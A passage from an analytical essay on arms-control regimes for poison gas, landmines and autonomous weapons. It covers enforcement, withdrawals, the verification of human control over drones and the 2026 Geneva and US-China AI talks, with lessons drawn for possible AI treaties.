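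Fear of retaliation probably did most to keep Britain and Germany from using gas, but it does not easily explain Germany's restraint in the last weeks of the war. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure, so concern for German civilians is unlikely to have held him back. By then his air force could barely deliver gas and some of those around him opposed using it, either of which could have been enough to prevent its use.

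### Victims who could not reply

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928 and broke it seven years later, when its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Ethiopia had also joined, but it had no gas to retaliate with and hardly any masks. Italy therefore had almost nothing to lose from retaliation (R−P was close to zero) and much more to gain from using gas than against a protected army (T−R was much larger). The League of Nations had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but left out oil, which Italy needed most.

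Japan used gas in China from 1937. It had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and China had little protection and no serious means of retaliating. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan continued. Japan almost never used gas against American troops. The same government had the same weapon and treated the two enemies differently, which a taboo would not explain, because it would have protected Chinese soldiers too. This contrast is therefore better evidence for deterrence than anything from Europe.

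Iraq and Iran were both parties to the Geneva Protocol when they went to war in 1980. Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and soon added tabun, the first use of a nerve agent in battle. Iran had almost no chemical weapons then, and many of its volunteers lacked proper masks. United Nations investigators confirmed the use of gas in 1984. Two years later the Security Council condemned Iraq by name but imposed no penalty. In 1988 Iraq used nerve agents in the offensive that recaptured the Faw peninsula, and it also gassed its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja, killing thousands. The Protocol did not protect the Kurds, because it covers only wars between states.

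In each of these wars, the victims detected the attacks and reported them publicly, but neither they nor anyone else punished the attacker much. Iraq's attacks did change the law. Zanders notes that in 1987 the Protocol gave the United Nations a legal basis for a permanent mechanism to investigate alleged use. According to NTI, governments reaffirmed the ban at a conference in Paris in January 1989. Four years later they opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature.

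### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

A party to the Convention promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The promise holds even if an enemy breaks it, so a victim of a gas attack may no longer retaliate with gas. The Convention replaces the threat of retaliation with inspections and collective penalties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections.

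Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare its chemical weapons, where it keeps them and the plants that made them. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to harm people with it, so a state may keep chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs.

Inspectors check a state's chemical weapons against its declaration and watch the state destroy them. The original deadline was 2007, with extensions possible until 2012. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, with the largest stockpile, finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared total in July 2023.

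Inspectors also make routine visits to commercial chemical plants, many of which could make chemical weapons agents or their ingredients. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. The strictest rules apply to nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Companies have trade secrets to protect during these visits, as the owners of AI data centres would if they were inspected.

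Any party can ask the OPCW to carry out a **challenge inspection** of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The suspect state cannot refuse, and it may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of the request. The suspect state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over access, and it can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. No government requested such an inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century. Accusers may fear that finding nothing would clear a guilty state.

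If a state breaks the rules, the Council can ask it to correct the breach by a deadline. If the state does not, the full membership can suspend its rights in the organisation or recommend joint action by other states. In grave cases, the membership can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty.

These steps work best on large arsenals, which need factories, storage and transport. They are much less likely to detect the few grams needed for an assassination. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In February 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive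 Council* (2026), five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog.

### Syria under the Convention

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes on the government of Bashar al-Assad, and Russia and the United States then pressed Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Convention that September, and the Security Council unanimously backed a plan for rapid destruction. Syria agreed because an outside power threatened force. Reciprocity played no part, since Syria's rebel opponents had no comparable arsenal.

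Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014 an international operation had shipped all of them out of the country during its civil war. Other governments destroyed them abroad and on an American ship. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants.

The attacks continued. Syrian government helicopters dropped chlorine, and in April 2017 an air attack with sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in response. A chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people in April 2018, and Britain and France joined the United States in retaliatory strikes. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. There were few allegations of chemical attacks after the 2018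 strikes, but by then Assad was also winning the war.

Removing the declared stockpile probably still saved lives. Most later attacks used chlorine, which is far less lethal than sarin and which Syria could lawfully own for treating water.

Inspectors had suspected since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They listed 26 unresolved issues, including large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. Their evidence showed that something was missing, but they could not find it while the government controlled where they went and whom they met. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) refers to "11 years of obstruction".

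Identifying who had carried out the attacks caused a separate dispute. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of them before Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give the organisation its own attribution team for Syria. Russia opposed this too, but it has no veto in the OPCW. In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces dropped at least one cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

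The penalties were mild and unlikely to matter much to a government willing to gas its own towns. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues, and Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state.

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and they have been learning how much his government hid. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), 19 of the 26 issues were still open in May 2026, and more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited just over 20 locations. They had also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

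Syria's cooperation has not always given inspectors control over the items they need to examine. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which the OPCW had asked Syria to keep in place, and found them gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Inspectors saw pieces there that may have come from the cylinders.

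In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights on a Qatari proposal co-sponsored by 66 states, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete every required measure first. As of May it had completed none, but the members had agreed in November 2025 that the Council could take partial progress into account. The members were rewarding a new government for its cooperation, and keeping the old condition would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy.

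Inspectors verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the newly found bombs, the first such destruction in the country since 2014, according to a report for the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In late November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

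### Allegations in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Convention, and each accuses the other of breaking it. Most of the laboratory evidence concerns CS, a tear gas. Police may use it against rioters, but the Convention bans it as a method of warfare because it can drive soldiers out of cover and into the path of other weapons. By March 2026 the OPCW had made three technical visits at Ukraine's request and confirmed CS in several battlefield samples. Those findings do not establish who used it. The OPCW's mandate to name perpetrators covers only Syria, and its members would have to agree to extend it.

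Ukraine has therefore investigated for itself. Its 79-page report was welcomed by 35 countries and the European Union, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia's envoy dismissed the report, saying it relied on a fabricated social media post. In July 2026 the same envoy alleged that in January and April Ukrainian forces had fired munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The Russian state outlet Vesti carried the claim in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Алешин, 2026). Russia has asked for a technical visit of its own, and in March 2026 it was still discussing the terms with the OPCW.

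Deterrence is weaker here than it was between Britain and Germany. Tear gas does far less damage than mustard gas or sarin, so neither side loses much if the other retaliates in kind, and doubt about who used it makes an international penalty less likely.

### Use and possession in AI

Most deployment limits for AI would resemble the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas but not its possession. A government that promises not to let software choose targets, or a developer that promises to hold back a model, still has the trained model and the chips to run it. Even after keeping the promise for years, it could break it in an afternoon. A ban on possession would remove that option, but checking it would require making sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model, and computer files are much easier to hide than bombs. Each side's ability to retaliate might also help enforce a ban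 on use, as British and German gas stockpiles did. But those stockpiles deterred partly because victims would have recognized a gas attack at once, whereas a developer can run a model internally without its rivals noticing.

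## Landmines: a treaty that the main rival never joined

At a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for countries to negotiate and sign a ban on landmines by the end of 1997. Austria had brought a draft, according to a United Nations legal note (2010), and sympathetic governments formed a core group to push the talks along. Delegates agreed the text in Oslo in September 1997, governments signed it in Ottawa that December, and it took effect in March 1999. Because the organisers did not need the consent of Russia, China or the United States, they got a strict ban, but none of those three countries joined it, and neither did India or Pakistan.

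### What members promise

Members of the Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. The ban does not cover mines designed for vehicles or charges that a watching soldier sets off. The convention allows no reservations, so members cannot keep a right to retaliate in kind, as many states did under the Geneva Protocol.

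A new member has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its mined land, although the other members can extend the clearance deadline. It may keep some mines for training, and it must report every year on its stocks and minefields. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), from the members' annual meeting, notes that the reporting rate remains low.

The Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW's inspectors. Members can ask a suspected violator for an explanation through the United Nations, and a majority can vote to send a team of experts, but in the treaty's first quarter-century they never sent one. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it. A committee of members talked to both governments, and at the December meeting members "took note" of what each had said. Almost a year later,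 the campaigners who monitor the treaty still attributed mine use on that border to unconfirmed actors.

### Stigma in place of inspectors

Those campaigners do much of the monitoring that the treaty does not provide for. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network active in more than 100 countries, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Its annual report, Landmine Monitor, names the governments and armed groups that lay or make mines. Enforcement then depends on stigma, a mechanism close to diffuse reciprocity, in which condemnation damages the reputation of governments that own the weapon.

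The United States offers some evidence that stigma can restrain a country that never joined the treaty. It stayed out because it wanted mines for the defence of South Korea. Yet Abramson (2026) recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that it stopped producing them, paid for more mine clearance than any other country, and used them only once after the treaty took effect, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. This restraint may have been easy, because American forces spent those years fighting insurgents far from home and had little use for minefields.

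American restraint weakened once mines looked useful. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded a 2022 policy that had confined American use to Korea. His memo lets commanders anywhere decide when to lay mines that deactivate themselves after a time, which the treaty also bans.

### Stockpiles and casualties

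Members have largely kept their promise to destroy their stockpiles. By late 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), 94 of them had destroyed more than 55 million mines in total. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks past their deadlines, which were in 2008 and 2010 respectively. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but Landmine Monitor now lists 12 that do so or have not ruled it out, all of them outside the treaty. Clearance has been slower. Of the 32 members with clearance deadlines still running, 26 have been clearing mines for 20 years or more, mostly because they lack money and safe access rather than will.

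The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that this was 10% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of those casualties were deaths, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the casualties.

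These figures are a poor measure of whether members comply. They include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and many victims set off explosives left behind years earlier. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), and neither country has joined the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents lay mines widely. Syria's total rose by more than half as people went home after the fall of Assad, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

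More worryingly, casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, as opposed to improvised ones, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. Russia, which has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, bears much of the responsibility for their return to large-scale use.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Lithuania had already left a sister treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode and then act much like mines. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024, citing the threat from Russia, and its withdrawal, the first by any country, took effect in March 2025.

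That same month, ministers from Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They argued that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. They also promised to keep observing humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. Finland's prime minister followed in April, and in June the Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

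| State | Notice to the United Nations | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. The Convention had 166 members before the exits and now has 162, including Lebanon, a new member.

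Leaving the treaty did not commit a country to buying mines, and Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that Estonia had no plans to do so. Finland and Poland, which each destroyed about a million mines as members, do plan to acquire them. By October 2026 Finland was moving to restart production and planned to build a million, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026). The Polish army has been consulting manufacturers, and a firm in Bydgoszcz hopes to make millions, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. Lithuania also intends to produce mines.

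### Exit rules and Ukraine's suspension

Treaties on the conduct of war usually let members leave, but many make it hard to leave during a war.

| Treaty | Notice | If the state is at war |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | Notice given during a war has no effect until peace is concluded and protected people have gone home |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | No special rule, but the state must cite extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests |
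| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Six months | If the state is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war does |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Six months | Same as the Ottawa Convention |

Without a bar on wartime withdrawal, a member could drop the rule as soon as following it became a disadvantage. But the bar also gives nervous governments a reason to leave early. If Finland had waited for an attack, it would have had to fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines. A government that thinks war might come next summer has to give notice this winter, even if it would much rather stay in the treaty and see what happens. The five withdrawals fit that logic, though the ministers may have cared as much about sending Moscow a message.

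Finland and Poland also faced a delay beyond the notice period, because both had to rebuild a mine-making industry. A state that still had a banned AI system would not face that extra delay, so the exit terms proposed for AI treaties would have to create more of the delay themselves.

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave the treaty by giving notice. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal at the end of June 2025, but in July the government instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the Convention has no provision for. Ukraine's best argument comes from the general law of treaties, which lets a state suspend its obligations after a fundamental change of circumstances. A full-scale invasion by a neighbour with a huge army and no duty to give up mines seems to qualify.

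However, that law applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee. The Ottawa Convention's drafters clearly foresaw war, since they banned mines "under any circumstances" and wrote an exit rule for members at war. If a member could suspend its obligations because of an invasion, the exit rule would bind almost none of the members it was written for. Ukraine also cannot present its step as an answer to a Russian breach, because Russia never joined the Convention. The objectors seem to have the better legal case.

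At least six countries, including Norway, Austria and Colombia, formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the Convention, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In December 2025 the members declared that the Convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so in their view Ukraine remains bound. They called on Ukraine to engage further with them but imposed no penalty. Landmine Monitor reported growing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2025, and in 2026 it found that Ukraine had been using mines.

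Members' one serious way to put pressure on Ukraine is to cut its foreign aid for mine clearance and related work, which came to $252 million in 2024, a third of all such funding worldwide. But cutting it would mainly hurt Ukrainians who live near minefields.

### Would the mines help?

The case for leaving the treaty depends on whether anti-personnel mines add to the weapons that members may already lawfully use. Armies mix them with anti-vehicle mines so that enemy soldiers can't easily remove the anti-vehicle mines by hand. Anti-personnel mines also slow infantry and keep them under fire, which matters to a country with a long border and few troops. Russian minefields helped to stall Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, but they contained both kinds of mine, so it's unclear from this case how much the banned kind contributed.

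Campaigners say the military advantage of landmines is not worth having. Gary Toombs, an explosives expert quoted in Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmines can no longer stop an enemy* (2025), argues that the harms to people, land and budgets "far outweigh any temporary military advantage".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a more detailed case in 1996, when it published a military study of 26 conflicts since 1940. The study concluded that anti-personnel mines had rarely, if ever, affected the outcome. It also found that even professional armies seldom managed to map and mark their minefields properly in combat, which casts doubt on promises to use mines responsibly. More recently, the ICRC's *These weapons belong in the past* emphasises the harm that lasts for decades after the fighting.

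The study is old, and a weapon can be useful without deciding the outcome of a war. Estonia might reasonably want mines that delay an invasion by three days if allied troops need that long to arrive. But a defender lays most of its mines on its own soil, where any it fails to clear will endanger its own citizens. That danger is a reason for restraint regardless of what the enemy does, and it doesn't apply to poison gas fired at distant cities.

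### Did the threat defeat the norm?

These events may show that unilateral restraint lasts only until a neighbour outside the treaty becomes dangerous, and geography supports this reading. Before 2025, eight members had a land border with Russia. Five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, which leaves only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus. Finland had stayed out until 2012, largely because of its border with Russia, so its restraint may always have depended on how safe it felt.

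For all five, the payoff from being the only side to hold back (S in the repeated game) had fallen. They were not retaliating for a broken promise, since Russia had made none. While war seemed remote, having no mines put Finland at little disadvantage, and a good reputation could make up for it, but after 2022 reputation was no longer enough.

On the other reading, most members stayed and the norm still binds them. The number of members is weak evidence for this, because most of the 162 have never faced anything like the Russian army. Norway is a better test because it is in NATO and borders Russia. It kept the ban and objected when Ukraine stopped observing it. Its foreign minister argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for others to use mines again. But Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, so Norway may have given up less by staying than Finland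 would have.

It also matters that the five states left openly rather than breaking the treaty in secret. They announced their plans, gave their reasons and waited out the six-month notice period, whereas Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty and hid part of its arsenal. In Morrow's data, too, democracies that had ratified a treaty broke it less often, even when the enemy had not ratified.

Stigma has been less effective as a punishment. In *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Human Rights Watch urged governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. In their final report, the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback, which New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama considered too weak. Several members acknowledged the leavers' security concerns. Many of the states best placed to shame the five are their NATO allies,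 who would have to help defend them. In October 2026 campaigners were still trying to stop the Finnish and Polish mine purchases, with a letter to the UN Secretary-General, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers, as Perttula reported in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (2026).

The treaty can still hinder the states that left, because those same allies, as members, may not help anyone do what it forbids. Germany, for example, is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, and its soldiers may not lay anti-personnel mines there or help Lithuanian troops lay them.

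## Autonomous weapons: a promise of human control that is hard to check

The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to Jurist, a legal news service. A landmine is a crude version of this, since nobody decides to attack the person who steps on it. Most governments that want to limit the newer weapons propose some version of a rule that a person must take part in decisions to use force. This rule is harder to check than a ban on mines, because investigators can find mines in the ground, but an attack leaves much the same wreckage whether a person or software chose the target.

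### Selecting, approving and stopping

With some drones, a pilot watches a video feed, selects a target such as a truck and steers the drone into it. In other systems, software searches the video, marks a likely target and waits for an operator to approve the attack. In a supervised system, the software attacks unless the operator stops it. Engineers usually describe an operator who selects targets or approves attacks as "in the loop", and one who can only stop an attack as "on the loop".

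A person can approve an attack with very little scrutiny. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry noted that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked for attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

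An operator whose only role is to stop an attack needs time to do it. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 6 kilometres away in 20 seconds, so navies have for decades given their close-range guns an automatic mode. Someone supervising 50 attack drones may have more time, but can't watch 50 video feeds at once.

All these arrangements would satisfy a rule that only required human involvement. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls for "meaningful human control", which implies that the person understands the situation and has time to judge it. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require anyone to approve each attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

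### Why a breach is hard to see

Many drones could run either with or without waiting for human approval to attack. The two versions can have the same camera, processor, explosive and recognition software, and differ in a single setting. Wreckage may show that a drone was able to choose its own targets, but it seldom shows whether the drone did so.

In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, and had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to confirm each attack. This is the best-known alleged case of weapons attacking without human control, and it remains unresolved because nobody has publicly established whether the drones were operating autonomously.

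Inspecting the drones beforehand would not verify human control either. Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the file, and check it again later. But this covers only the drones they examine, on the day they examine them, and an army could load different software that night. Even an honest army would find it hard to accept a freeze on the software, because drone units have to keep updating it as the enemy changes its jamming.

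Jamming also gives armies a reason to remove the human. It cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres. Russian and Ukrainian forces have responded with drones that lock on to a target the pilot has selected and finish the attack alone. A person still chooses the target, but the drone's software can already recognise and follow vehicles, so letting it look for its own targets when the link fails is a small further step. If 30 of every 100 piloted drones got through the jamming, and 60 would get through if they could choose their own targets, an army that kept the rule of human control would give up half its potential hits.

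Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The fibre limits their range and can snag or break, but where it works, an army gains much less from removing the pilot. Better control links might therefore improve compliance more than inspections would, because they reduce the incentive to cheat.

Proper inspection would also expose military secrets. Someone who could study the recognition software might learn what the weapon looks for and how certain it must be before it attacks, and so how to hide from it or fool it with decoys. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment because inspectors are usually looking for something else, but inspectors of an autonomous weapon would need to examine the same software the state wants to keep secret.

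All this makes q, the chance of detecting a breach, very small in the repeated game. With the earlier payoffs of R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, a 2% chance of detection per round deters cheating only if T, the payoff from cheating, is no more than 3.36. A government would therefore be tempted to cheat if it gained more than 12% over mutual restraint, and doubling the number of successful attacks is probably worth more than that.

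### What reviews, sealed records and inquiries can prove

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers might measure how often the software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, or how much time operators have to reject a target. China and Russia are parties to the Protocol, and the United States is not, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

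The government that wants the weapon carries out the review itself and does not have to publish the result. A careful review can therefore reassure that government's commanders and lawyers, but it gives a rival almost no evidence. The review also covers the weapon only as it was at the time, and states have not agreed on how much a software update must change the weapon before it needs another review.

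Sealed records would produce evidence about individual attacks. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both physicists, proposed them in a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. For each attack, the control station stores what the operator saw, what command the operator gave and when.
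2. The army keeps the file secret, but calculates its digital fingerprint and immediately deposits that with a neutral body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file's contents.
3. If someone later questions the attack, the army gives the file to the neutral body in confidence.
4. The neutral body recalculates the fingerprint. If it matches the deposited one, nobody has altered the file since the army sealed it.

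A match does not show that the file was accurate when it was made. Software could record an approval that no one gave, and an operator could press the button every two seconds without looking at the screen. An army could also fly some drones that keep no records. Its victims could help expose this, because they know when and where the attacks happened and could ask for the file on a particular strike. If the army had no file, it would have to explain why, though it could still deny that the drone was its own. Sealed records are most useful to a state that has followed the rule and wants to prove it.

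Investigators of suspicious incidents could gather other evidence, such as wreckage, intercepted radio signals and testimony from the crew. If a drone hit a vehicle that arrived only after jamming had cut every link to the drone, they would have good grounds to conclude that no person had selected the vehicle as a target. They could also compare the software version named in a sealed record with the version the army's lawyers reviewed, which would partly deal with the problem of updates.

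Investigators need access, and the suspected party usually controls much of it. Additional Protocol I provides for a standing International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which can investigate only where the states concerned have accepted its authority. In its first 30 years it led one field investigation, into an explosion that killed a paramedic in eastern Ukraine in 2017. Russia withdrew its general acceptance of the Commission's authority in 2019.

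### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Each of its protocols restricts a type of weapon, such as booby traps or blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. At their review conference in Geneva on 16–21 November 2026, the members had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

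Most participants wanted a legally binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes in its total states that were only open to the idea. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Jurist reports that Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law already covers these weapons.

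China's long-standing position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. A 2022 Chinese paper defined unacceptable weapons as those that operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, and can teach themselves new functions that people did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a weapon with a working off switch might fall outside the ban. Published accounts of the Geneva conference blame mainly Russia and the United States for the outcome.

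*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes to the text through the week. Løvold favours a treaty, but the successive wordings show clearly enough what happened.

| Stage | What members would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", with the choice still open |
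| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had already blocked the agenda on Monday. Its head of delegation reportedly said later in the week that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The majority kept weakening the text to win Russian and American consent, and by 2:00 on Saturday the majority had given up a guaranteed treaty. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

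Under the final wording, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, and any of them will be able to block that too. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That description seems generous, since the text commits nobody to any particular limit. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

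The consensus rule gave the most bargaining power to the states that wanted least, because they lost nothing if the talks failed. The rule does have a purpose, since a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the most important armies. Campaigners against landmines faced the same choice in May 1996, when a CCW review conference tightened the rules on mines without banning them. They went outside the CCW and got a ban, the Ottawa Convention, but the main military powers did not join it.

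Løvold concludes that governments serious about AI weapons will now have to work outside the CCW. They could probably agree on stronger rules outside it, but stigma would be harder to use than it was with mines, because campaigners could rarely show who had broken the rules. Even the protocol the majority wanted might not have solved this problem, since the CCW's existing protocols have no inspectors.

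### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have meanwhile been talking directly. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The United States kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told CCTV News that China respected the American term. ABC News'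 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The channel does not limit any use of AI, but it might keep an accident from becoming a crisis. If an unmanned Chinese boat rammed an American ship, Beijing could quickly say that the software had failed. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it, which is Morrow's problem of noise. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before such an incident happens.

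Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to next exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

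Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding about military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

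A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a truck to attack, while a rule about launching major operations would let a president order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

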